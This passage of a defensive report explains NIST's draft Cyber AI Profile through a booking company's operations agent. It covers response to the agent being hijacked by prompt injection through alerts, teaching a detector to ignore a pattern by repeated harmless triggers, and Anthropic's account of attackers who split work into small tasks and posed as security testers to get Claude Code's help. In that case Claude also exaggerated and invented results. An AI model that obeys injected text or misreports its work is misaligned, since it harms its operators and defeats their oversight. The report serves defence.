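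The company needs a backup made before the attack began, which may be weeks before the alarm. Even that backup may not help. The Cyber AI Profile warns in its row on resilience (PR.IR-03) that older versions of a model may have the same weakness, and that a resistant version may be difficult to build. Prompt injection is a weakness of this kind. If no resistant version is available, the company has to restore the agent with fewer permissions or leave it off.

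### A response plan for the operations agent

The booking company's plan should fit on one page, because someone will read it at three in the morning.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | The agent meets a condition for a complete stop, or an engineer suspects a hijacking | Control program or on-call engineer |
| 2. Decision | The engineer confirms the stop without asking anyone, then rings the head of operations | On-call engineer |
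| 3. Stop | Halt the control program and cancel its queued and running scripts | On-call engineer |
| 4. Revoke | Block the agent's account at the cloud provider, stop issuing new credentials, cancel those still valid, then cancel the key to the model supplier | On-call engineer |
| 5. Preserve | Copy the logs, alerts, requests and version records to storage the agent cannot reach | Second engineer |
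| 6. Restore | Check login rights and network rules, then return the servers to their last approved sizes, then check the booking data and restore it only if it has changed | Both engineers |
| 7. Inform | Contact the model supplier and, if data leaked, a lawyer and the affected customers | Head of operations |
| 8. Restart | Remove the hostile text, check the agent's scripts and instructions, issue new credentials and run it for a week with suggestions only | Head of operations |

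Network rules should be restored before servers, because the attacker may have changed the rules to open a way in, which would leave a repaired server open to a second attack. The agent should be restored last because the alert that hijacked it may still be in the queue, and a clean copy would read it again.

Restoring the booking data from a backup would delete any bookings made since the backup. In the attack on the three servers, the agent changed only their sizes, so once the engineers have checked the data, they should leave it as it is.

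### How the plan could fail

Suppose the company tries the plan in a drill. A colleague sends a test alert that makes the agent appear hijacked, and the on-call engineer starts a timer.

The engineer remembers the model supplier's key and cancels it first. This stops the model from making new decisions, but two approved scripts are already in the queue and both run. Next the engineer tells the credential service to stop issuing credentials. The agent's latest credential is valid for another 11 minutes, long enough to run hundreds of commands. The plan had these steps in the right order, but it was on an internal site hosted on a server the agent manages, and that server was down.

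The second engineer then finds a copy of the senior engineer's old administrator key in a settings file. The company had meant to cancel that key when it gave the agent its own account, but a weekly backup job still used it. In a real attack, a script could have used the old key to bypass every limit the company had put on the agent's account.

While the agent is off, 30 alerts arrive. Nobody on duty has resized a server by hand since spring, and after an hour the engineer is tempted to turn the agent back on. That would take only a minute, but the test alert is still in the queue. The company could remove that temptation by having staff handle the alerts by hand one night a month and requiring the head of operations to approve any restart.

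## Using AI in an organisation's own cyber defence

While the booking company's agent was off during the drill, the engineers had to handle 30 alerts by hand. The Defend Focus Area covers using AI for this kind of work, especially in security teams that get far more alerts than they can read. Megas and colleagues list 16 kinds of use, from explaining technical risks in business language to predicting when hardware will need replacing. Five matter most to a team that has to catch and stop attacks.

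### What the AI does and what a person decides

**Sorting alerts.** The AI reads alerts from other security tools, moves those that look most serious to the top and may suggest a response. An analyst decides whether each one is a real attack. Someone also has to decide how far down the list the team will read, because if nobody reads past the 100th alert, the AI has in effect dismissed the rest.

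An anomaly detection model learns how each user or computer normally behaves and flags anything different, such as an accountant downloading 4,000 files on a Sunday. Nobody has to write a rule for that behaviour in advance. But the model can't tell whether the accountant is preparing for an audit or a thief is using the accountant's password, so a person has to ring the accountant and ask.

In **automated response**, the AI locks an account or disconnects a computer before anyone has looked at the alarm. People decide beforehand which actions it may take and for how long, and they decide afterwards whether to reverse them.

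**Compliance checks.** The AI compares the company's settings and policies with the laws and contracts that apply to it, and lists the gaps. In the row on legal requirements (GV.OC-03), the Cyber AI Profile also suggests that AI could correct violations in real time, although the row's general column says compliance will require human oversight. Turning encryption back on is probably safe to automate. Closing a network port that a policy forbids could cut off a supplier, so a person should decide that. A person also has to interpret ambiguous rules.

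**Cooperating agents.** One agent might look for attacks, another investigate and a third respond, with each checking the others. People set each agent's permissions and decide when to stop the group. The checks are less useful if all the agents run on the same model, because they may miss the same attacks. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, but two that tend to miss the same attacks could still miss nearly 10%, so one of the checkers should run on a different model or apply a fixed rule.

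Other uses on the list, such as drafting incident reports, carry less risk because a person can correct a draft before it has any effect.

### Precision, recall and overrides

In GV.OV-03, the row on reviewing performance, the draft Cyber AI Profile recommends measuring precision, recall and human override rates. It doesn't define them, but the usual definitions are simple.

- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real attacks.
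- **Recall** is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm.
- The **override rate** is the share of the AI's decisions or suggestions that people reverse.

A buyer also needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. A detector with a low false alarm rate can still have very poor precision, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. The table compares two settings of the same detector on a hypothetical network with 100,000 events a day, 10 of which are attacks.

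| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Attacks caught per day | 9.9 | 9 |
| False alarms per day | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Precision | About 1% | About 47% |
| Attacks missed | One every ten days | One a day |
| Checking time, at five minutes an alarm | 84 hours a day | 95 minutes a day |

The strict setting misses about 330 more attacks a year. Missing them may be acceptable if they are crude password guesses that a second login step would stop, but not if each one could reach customer records.

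The sensitive setting catches those extra attacks only if someone checks its alarms, which would take more than ten full-time analysts every day. A team that can check only 100 alarms a day, picked at random, would find about one attack with the sensitive setting and nine with the strict one. For each extra attack it catches, the sensitive setting adds about 1,100 false alarms, which take some 90 hours to check.

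Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly, is almost useless on this network because a detector that never raises an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. The draft Cyber AI Profile also warns in ID.IM-01 that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can obscure results. A detector with 90% precision and 50% recall misses half of all attacks, yet it has the same F1 score (0.64) as one with 50% precision and 90% recall, which misses one in ten.

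Analysts can measure a detector's precision by recording which alarms were real. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the attacks it missed. In its policy row (GV.PO-01), the draft Cyber AI Profile recommends human review to combat false positives and false negatives, but people who review only alarms will never see a false negative. To estimate recall, the company has to run harmless imitation attacks and count how many the detector catches. If it catches 18 out of 20, the estimated recall is 90%, but with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Recall may be even lower for attacks that the testers didn't think of.

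A high override rate suggests that the AI is making poor decisions, and Megas and colleagues recommend using the rate to find improvements (ID.IM-03). A rate near zero may mean that the AI is excellent or that analysts are approving everything unread. Planting a few wrong suggestions in the queue each month, as in the drill for on-call engineers, would show whether analysts are checking them.

### Confidence thresholds and named approvers

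Under GV.OC-05, the draft Cyber AI Profile recommends human checks and confidence thresholds for AI defences. A detector often gives each alarm a confidence score between 0 and 1. A company could let the AI act alone on alarms that score above 0.95, send those between 0.3 and 0.95 to an analyst, and only log the rest.

A score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance of an attack. To check, the company can take past alarms that scored about 0.95 and count how many were real. If only 60% were, the threshold for letting the AI act alone is too low. The company should repeat the check after every update, since a new version may score the same event differently.

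Under GV.RR-01, which is rated 1 under Defend, the organisation identifies the leaders who approve and oversee defensive actions by AI. Answering for those actions is a separate job, covered by GV.RR-02. At the booking company, a director could approve automatic account locks in advance, accepting that they will sometimes lock out real customers. The head of operations would review the locks, reverse the wrong ones and deal with complaints.

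The director's approval should name the action, the systems it covers, the minimum score, the time limit and the maximum number of times the AI may take the action in an hour. A general approval of "automated response" would be risky because it would also cover any new kinds of action the product's supplier added in an update.

Analysts also need training to recognise hallucinations and manipulated output (PR.AT-01). For example, if an AI summary mentions a suspicious login at 02:14, the analyst should find that login in the original log before acting on it.

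### How an attacker can retrain a detector

If a detector keeps learning, an attacker can teach it to ignore an alarm without anyone changing its settings, as the draft's example in GV.SC-01 shows.

A simple model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a detector estimates the chance that a pattern is an attack as (*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past alarms for the pattern and *c* is the number that analysts confirmed as attacks. It raises an alarm only if the estimate is at least 5%. The attacker triggers the pattern harmlessly once a day, and each time an analyst finds nothing wrong and dismisses the alarm. After 18 dismissals the estimate is 1/20, or exactly 5%. After the 19th, less than three weeks after the attacker began, it is 1/21 and the alarms stop.

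The analysts made no obvious mistake, and most of the company's figures improve. Precision rises because there are fewer false alarms, and analysts have fewer decisions to override, but recall falls. The draft Cyber AI Profile advises checking that a fall in false alarms has not come with missed attacks (GV.OV-01). Here, the company would find out only by planting an imitation attack that uses the same pattern.

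If learning is turned off, which is one of the draft's two remedies, the detector will increasingly flag normal activity as suspicious as staff change jobs and software changes its behaviour. A reasonable compromise is to retrain the detector monthly on checked data, then test it against a fixed set of known attacks before putting it into use. Someone should also investigate why a supposedly harmless pattern keeps coming back, since 19 identical false alarms are suspicious in themselves.

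### What AI defence has achieved

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* on 20 November 2026. GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a meeting of experts over several days. It found that defenders use AI to analyse large amounts of network data quickly, including traffic, and to search source code for flaws.

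GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* similarly reports that AI's cyber capabilities are changing faster than anyone can measure them. Most of the risks that GAO's experts identified concern generative AI, but defenders have used other kinds of AI for decades, so a buyer should ask which parts of a security product use a language model.

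The World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026) reports that organisations that use AI extensively in security shortened breaches by about 80 days and cut their average cost by $1.9 million. These figures are weak evidence that AI caused the improvement, because larger companies with more money and technical experience adopt AI more often and might handle breaches better even without it.

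The most detailed figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly, to look for flaws in their own software. In about a month they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

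Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. These were the results for serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had assessed them | 1,752 |
| The assessors found that they were real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| The assessors agreed that they were high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
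| Anthropic had reported them to the software's maintainers, some without assessment | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Both percentages measure precision, and they are fairly good evidence because independent security firms did most of the assessments. Nobody can calculate recall, because the number of flaws the model missed is unknown.

The last two rows show how much work remains after the AI has found a flaw. People have to reproduce it, report it, and write and test a repair. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities had been patched by then, or about 6%. The figure is low partly because many maintainers had only recently received the reports. Companies fixing their own code were faster, and patched over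 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic has withheld the details and expects readers to trust it. He also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic withheld the details because attackers could use them before users have updated their software. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check the partners' total of 10,000.

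Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Only one of the benchmarks is specifically about defence, in which models write rules for detecting attacks in logs.

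Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

The result was much more modest for curl, a heavily audited software library for transferring data, where Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false positives, a precision of 20%. Other AI tools had already scanned the code, so there were probably few flaws left to find. As with the network detector, precision falls when real cases are rare, even if the tool makes few mistakes. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main practical advantages in this work are fewer false positives and better judgement of severity, both of which save people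 time.

Glasswing supports using AI to find flaws in a company's own software (ID.RA-01), if the company has people to fix them. Glasswing is poor evidence for automatic blocking, because people could check each flaw before anyone acted on it. A team choosing an alert-sorting or blocking product still has to run its own test, for instance by letting the product suggest actions for a month without carrying them out.

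### Acting at once or waiting for a person

An attacker using AI can do a lot of damage before an engineer can respond. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, therefore calls for AI defences that monitor constantly and fix problems before an attacker can benefit. But an automatic system can also repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. The policy options in the GAO assessment include requiring human authorisation for consequential actions by AI, and restricting autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it has been certified.

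A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the harm an attacker would do while the company waits for a person, and *C* the harm from acting on a false alarm. Waiting causes an average harm of *pL*, and acting at once causes (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting at once therefore causes less harm when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to respond, and an attacker could do $10,000 of damage in that time. Wrongly locking one customer's account for ten minutes costs about $50, so an automatic lock makes sense if *p* is above 0.5%. About 1% of the sensitive detector's alarms are real, so even those justify a lock. Wrongly taking the whole booking site offline for ten minutes might cost $10,000, which raises the threshold to 50%. The strict detector's alarms fall just below that, since 47% of them are real.

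The calculation leaves out attackers who learn the rule. An attacker could fake an attack on hundreds of customers' accounts to make the company lock them all, so automatic actions need an hourly limit. The calculation also assumes that the person makes the right decision, which is unlikely if they have already seen 300 false alarms that day.

For the booking company, these rules would be a reasonable start.

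| Action | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lock a customer's account | The AI, at once | Ten minutes, and at most 20 accounts an hour |
| Disconnect an employee's laptop | The AI, at once | Until the on-call engineer has checked it |
| Suspend the operations agent | The AI, at once | Until the head of operations allows a restart |
| Change network rules | The on-call engineer | One change per approval |
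| Take the booking site offline | The head of operations | Until the attack is over |

The company also needs a way to defend itself when the AI fails. GAO's options include a fallback for critical functions, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures. It could keep a fixed rule that locks any account after ten wrong passwords, which would work even if the AI product were offline or an attacker had retrained it. Staff would still have to investigate alerts without the AI's help. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns defenders to maintain human expertise as they automate. The monthly night when staff handle alerts by hand would be a good time to switch off the AI product too.

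## Preparing for attacks carried out with AI

The Thwart Focus Area covers attacks carried out with AI, which defensive AI often has to deal with. It applies even to organisations with no AI of their own, since anyone can receive a phone call faked with AI. Megas and colleagues expect many such attacks to go undetected until defenders know more about how attackers use AI.

### How AI changes an attack

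Megas and colleagues warn that the speed and scale of attacks made with AI may leave defenders too little time to take countermeasures on their usual timetable. Because these attacks are easy to launch, people with little skill can attempt what once took an expert. The draft addresses adaptability only by mentioning the "dynamic and optimized nature of AI", which it doesn't explain. The phrase presumably means that an attacker's AI can change its approach when something fails, as the attacking agent in *Conartist* did.

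The draft gives three examples, starting with deception. Attackers can use AI to fake messages, voices and video, and to build realistic malicious websites. They can also use what people post online to profile each target and gradually win that person's trust. Criminals used to reserve this much effort for a few valuable victims, but with AI they can try it on every employee of a 400-person company.

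Another example is malware that changes its form. AI can help produce a version that does the same damage but doesn't match the patterns that virus scanners look for. Some malware also runs only in a computer's memory or hides its instructions in a harmless-looking type of file.

In the last example, an agent carries out several stages of an attack, such as collecting passwords and moving to other machines, using the same scanners and password crackers as a human attacker.

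### The evidence behind the draft

Megas and colleagues cite four reports, references 11 to 14, for their claim that AI is becoming more capable of attacks.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, analyses more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It sets out seven typical kinds of attack and looks for the bottlenecks in each, meaning the stages that take the most time, money or skill. If an attack takes ten days and six are spent finding a flaw, an AI that made every other stage instant would save only four days, while one that found the flaw in an hour would save nearly six. A model's average score on hacking tests may not show this difference.

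The team also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including six of the ten easiest but only one of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them fundamentally new abilities. They also thought too little testing covered scouting targets, avoiding detection and staying inside a system, where AI showed considerable potential.

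Two other references also cover testing. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* is a 2023 benchmark for secure coding by language models, so it is a weak guide to agents in 2026. OCCULT, by Kouremetis and colleagues, simulates realistic attacks instead of setting all-or-nothing puzzles. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that OCCULT's preliminary results indicated a significant advance in what AI can do for attackers.

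The fourth reference, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

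According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, performing several operations per second at its busiest. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

| Task | Claude's time | Human operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a target, find a flaw, break in and look around | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Log in to a database, copy it and sort the contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

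Together, the two tasks take three to ten hours, plus any wait for approval. An attack that began at six in the evening could therefore be over by four in the morning. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour break-in could in principle supervise 24 of them at once.

The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Outsiders can't verify most of these figures because Anthropic holds the records.

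The four reports are a narrow basis for 106 Thwart cells. About 30 of the cells cite Rodriguez and colleagues, whose test used a model from early 2025. Another 42 have no AI-specific references yet, including 18 of the 21 cells in Respond and Recover. A team that wants to read about responding to an AI-assisted attack will therefore find very little there.

### Attacks and tests in 2026

GAO describes two cases from 2026, both based on industry reports. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into several devices using passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

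The June case involved more preparation. An attacker built a laboratory where several AI agents tested malware against different security products. The agents collected new techniques from published security research, tried them out and reported the results, much as a security company does to improve its scanner.

GAO concludes that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. It lists agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input as an emerging trend. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* describes how quickly this trend developed. In the "vibe hacking" cases that Anthropic reported in the summer of 2025, people still directed the operations. In the September campaign, people stepped in much less often, although the attack was larger.

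Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a bigger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques these accounts used, but it also banned others that it couldn't assess as thoroughly. The sample is useful for studying methods, but it can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are because it leaves out attackers who used other companies' models or escaped notice.

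Estimates of what agents can do alone go out of date quickly. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

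That finding now looks out of date, because the test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that an agent can link several stages of an attack without help. The incidents don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

Benchmarks, including those behind Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, also suggest rapid progress, but their results still can't be compared on an agreed scale. A company that plans its defences around one published score is therefore likely to underestimate next year's attackers.

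### The 24 outcomes rated 1

The outcomes with a 1 under Thwart fall into six rough groups.

| Group | Subcategories | What the Thwart cells ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and staff | GV.RM-02, GV.RR-03, GV.RR-04 | Reconsider how much risk to accept; pay for layers of defence; hire and train enough people to keep pace |
| Known weaknesses | ID.RA-01, ID.RA-04, ID.RA-07, ID.RA-08, PR.PS-02, PR.PS-03 | Find and fix flaws faster; watch for weaknesses that small changes introduce; replace neglected software and hardware |
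| Deception | ID.RA-03, PR.AT-01, PR.AT-02 | Train staff on faked messages, voices and video; give incident responders extra training |
| Access | PR.AA-01, PR.AA-05, PR.PS-05, PR.IR-01 | Keep firm rules on accounts, permissions and new software; add protection such as multi-factor authentication |
| Detection | PR.PS-04, DE.CM-01, DE.AE-06, DE.AE-07 | Log and monitor continuously; tell every team that an attack may affect |
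| Response | ID.RA-06, RS.MA-03, RS.AN-03, RS.AN-06 | Look for signs that the attacker used AI; use the findings to strengthen defences |

Eight of the 24 cells recommend standard cybersecurity practices and add at most a reason for the high rating or a pointer to the Defend column. For example, the row on responses to risk (ID.RA-06) is rated 1 because AI raises the general level of threat and makes attacks easier to attempt, but the controls stay the same. Most of the other cells recommend familiar work done sooner, more often or by more people.

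The draft Cyber AI Profile's most unusual request is in RS.AN-03, which asks investigators to search explicitly for signs that the attacker used AI. Great speed could be a sign, although an ordinary script is fast too. This finding would help organisations that share information about threats. It matters less to the booking company, which would have to cancel the same stolen passwords whether or not the attacker used AI.

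Doing ordinary security faster helps in some cases, but other measures work regardless of speed. Suppose the booking company's on-call engineer gets a phone call from someone who sounds like the head of operations and wants a network port opened at once. Training may help the engineer notice a poor imitation, but attackers' imitations will improve. A rule that the engineer must call back on the number in the company directory works no matter how good the imitation is. None of the three cells on deception includes such a rule.

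Letting a server run only approved programs (PR.PS-05) also helps against malware that changes its form. A scanner has to recognise each new version, and the attacker in GAO's June case could keep testing versions until one got through. On a server with this restriction, a new version would not be approved, so the attacker would have to misuse a program that is, which is possible but harder.

Large-scale attacks make gaps in ordinary measures more dangerous. Suppose 380 of the company's 400 employees use multi-factor authentication. An attacker who has everyone's password and tries ten accounts at random has about a 40% chance of getting into at least one of the 20 unprotected ones. A program that tries all 400 accounts will get into all 20 unprotected ones, so 95% coverage offers little protection against an attacker who uses such a program.

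### Counting the days before a patch

The need for speed is clearest in patching. Under Thwart, ID.RA-01 calls for companies to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than previous policies required, but it sets no deadline.

Suppose the booking company installs updates every 30 days. A supplier announces a flaw and releases the update on the same day, which could fall anywhere in the company's cycle. If attacks begin *t* days later, the company is exposed for at most 30 − *t* days. The average exposure is (30 − *t*)² / 60 days, counting flaws patched before attacks begin as zero. For a cycle of *c* days, the average is (*c* − *t*)² / (2*c*), if *t* is no more than *c*.

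The delay between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it varies from flaw to flaw. In Anthropic's 2025 case, Claude took one to four hours to get from a first scan to a foothold. That is the length of one break-in rather than the delay after an announcement, but it gives an idea of how short the delay could become. The last row of the table uses four hours as a pessimistic assumption about an attacker who starts as soon as the supplier announces the flaw. The other delays in the table are also assumptions.

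| Attacks begin after | 30-day cycle: average exposure | 30-day cycle: longest | 7-day cycle: average exposure | 7-day cycle: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.3 days | 16 days | None | None |
| 5 days | 10.4 days | 25 days | 0.3 days | 2 days |
| 1 day | 14.0 days | 29 days | 2.6 days | 6 days |
| 4 hours | 14.8 days | 29.8 days | 3.3 days | 6.8 days |

Under the 30-day cycle, average exposure more than triples when the delay falls from 14 days to one. A further fall to four hours adds less than a day. With a four-hour delay, nearly all the exposure comes from the company's own timetable. If there were one serious flaw a month, the company would be exposed for about 178 days a year under the 30-day cycle and about 40 under a weekly one.

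Exposed servers aren't necessarily attacked, and servers that outsiders can't reach can usually wait longer for updates. Quick updates can also be risky because a faulty one can take the booking site offline. The company could install urgent updates on its public servers within a day of release, after a short test on an isolated copy, and update everything else weekly. In the four-hour case, its public servers would be exposed for at most 20 hours per flaw.

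A faster timetable doesn't help if attackers find a flaw before the supplier has an update. Suppliers can use AI to shorten the wait for an update. Google (2026) told a congressional hearing in June that it uses tools such as CodeMender to find flaws and strengthen open-source software. But people still have to check and release the repairs, which was the slow part of Project Glasswing. Until an update arrives, the company can only restrict access to the affected program or switch it off.

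### Whether basic measures are enough

Some of the evidence suggests that basic measures still stop many AI-assisted attacks. The February attacker used old passwords on devices without multi-factor authentication, and the group in Anthropic's report relied on common tools. One of GAO's policy options is to apply fundamental cybersecurity practices better. On this view, a company that has not put these basic measures in place gains little from buying special protection against AI.

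Others think current practice is too slow. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term because it shortens key stages of an attack and makes sophisticated methods easier to use. Giovanni Vigna, who co-wrote the study, believes that investment and collaboration could eventually shift the advantage to defenders, but that cybersecurity will have to improve quickly. Anthropic tells security teams to assume that cybersecurity has already changed fundamentally and to start experimenting with AI for defence.

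Neither side has counted how many AI-assisted attacks basic measures stop. Two cases from GAO can't settle the question, and known break-ins are a biased sample. Attackers who can try thousands of targets will get into the weakest ones first, so many reported break-ins will involve targets that lacked basic measures, even if the same attackers could also beat better defences.

Multi-factor authentication, lists of approved programs and the ring-back rule will probably remain valuable as attacks speed up, because they don't require anyone to react faster than the attacker. Patching and responding to alarms depend on speed, and patching monthly or reviewing the night's alerts each morning is now too slow for systems that outsiders can reach.

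Under Thwart, the draft rates containing incidents (RS.MI-01) a 2, although it warns that attacks may adapt to avoid detection and recommends blocking or isolating systems. Recover has no 1s. If an attacker can get from a first scan to a copied database in three to ten hours, most of it overnight, containment should be a 1 under Thwart, as it is under Secure. The booking company already lets its defensive AI disconnect an employee's laptop without waiting for a person. It should extend that rule to any server that suddenly starts copying the customer database, and accept that a false alarm will sometimes interrupt a legitimate backup.

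## Choosing specific controls from NIST's other work on agents

The booking company made its own rule to isolate a server that starts copying the customer database. The draft Cyber AI Profile describes only outcomes, so a company has to look elsewhere for specific controls. NIST has a catalogue of controls for all kinds of systems and is working out how to adapt it to agents, but much of that work was still unfinished in December 2026.

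### What an overlay does to a control

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, contains safeguards, called controls, against hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters and other threats. Each control has a code, a short requirement and a discussion that explains it. Some requirements have blanks, called parameters, for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it reviews accounts. Many controls have enhancements, which are optional additions numbered in brackets.

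Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST offers three baselines, starting sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a set of controls to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, change their wording, add guidance and fill in the parameters. NIST adds that organisations may use as many or as few of an overlay's suggestions as they like.

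COSAiS, the project to write overlays for AI, began with a concept paper in August 2025. It has five planned uses:

- generative AI, such as an assistant that writes text
- predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications
- a single agent, for which Digital Health Insights gives the examples of coding assistants and enterprise copilots
- several agents that work together
- the development of AI models

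An organisation can combine overlays. The booking company's agent runs on a generative model, so the company would probably use the overlays for generative AI and for single agents.

### The agent overlays do not exist yet

In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) planned to publish the overlays as a series of reports.

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
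| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using agents, alone or in groups |

NIST planned to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and the others during 2026 and 2027, finishing the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December 2026, however, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and the outline. NIST had renamed the project COSIS in October, so a search for news of it should include both its old and new names.

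The agent overlays therefore describe the systems they will cover but contain no controls yet. They are also last in the planned order, although agents can do more damage than most predictive systems.

For now, the outline for predictive AI is the best guide to what an overlay will look like. It contains 11 worked examples and lists 48 more controls and enhancements for possible inclusion. All 11 examples add to the control's discussion, one also fills in a parameter, and none changes the requirement. If the agent overlays follow this pattern, they will mostly explain how to apply existing controls to agents.

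A company can't simply borrow the predictive overlay for an agent. For example, to detect unauthorised commands (SI-3(8)), NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for database commands typed into web forms. Such a check might catch a command in the name field of a booking form, but it would miss a polite sentence asking whoever maintains the server to make it smaller, which a language model could still obey.

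The outline also assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. That baseline contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements, and a private company of 400 people has probably never worked through them. NIST intends to revisit the assumption. Until it does, a small company that adopts an overlay should check that it has the ordinary control that each AI-specific suggestion builds on.

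### From PR.AA-05 to AC-6

The booking company can still choose a control for an outcome without an agent overlay. For example, outcome PR.AA-05 covers access permissions, and the corresponding SP 800-53 controls include AC-6 (least privilege). AC-6 allows users and "processes acting on behalf of users" only the access they need for their tasks, so it applied to agents before NIST wrote about them.

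NIST confirms this reading in its outline, where the discussion of AC-6 lists AI agents among the non-human identities to which least privilege applies. NIST suggests giving automated services their own unshared identities and limiting each one to specific data and computing resources. It also expects that the access people and their automated helpers need will change over a system's life, which is a good reason to review that access.

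The company can then write its own small overlay by filling in AC-6 and four of its enhancements.

| Control | Requirement, in short | In the moderate baseline | The company's version for its agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Allow only the access a task needs | Yes | Four kinds of change on 40 servers |
| AC-6(5) | Restrict privileged accounts to chosen people or roles | Yes | Senior engineers only; the agent gets no administrator account |
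| AC-6(7) | Review privileges at set intervals and remove unneeded ones | Yes | Every month, and whenever the agent gets a new tool or model |
| AC-6(8) | Stop chosen software from running with more rights than its user | No | For staff requests, the agent can do only what the person asking may do |
| AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | Yes | Every restart, resize and network change, with the alert or request behind it |

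AC-6(8) addresses the case of the sales trainee who asks the agent for a change that trainees may not make. It isn't in any of the three baselines, so a company that adopted only the moderate baseline could miss this problem. The enhancement also doesn't quite fit an agent that responds to alerts at night, because no employee is using it then and the company has to decide whose rights set the limit. The booking company gives the agent a 15-minute credential for the server named in the alert. An agent overlay could settle this question for everyone.

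Working from controls also makes it easier to decide what evidence to check. The draft Cyber AI Profile doesn't list acceptable evidence, but SP 800-53A, a companion to the catalogue, has an assessment procedure for each control, covering which documents to examine, whom to interview and what to test. For AC-6(7), an assessor could compare the record of last month's review with the agent's live permissions.

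AC-6 limits what a hijacked agent can do but doesn't prevent the hijacking. For that, the company could consider other controls on NIST's list for the predictive overlay, such as restricting inputs to trusted sources (SI-10(5)), filtering outputs (SI-15) and isolating processes (SC-39). Restricting inputs is difficult for an agent that has to read alerts containing customers' text.

### The January request for information

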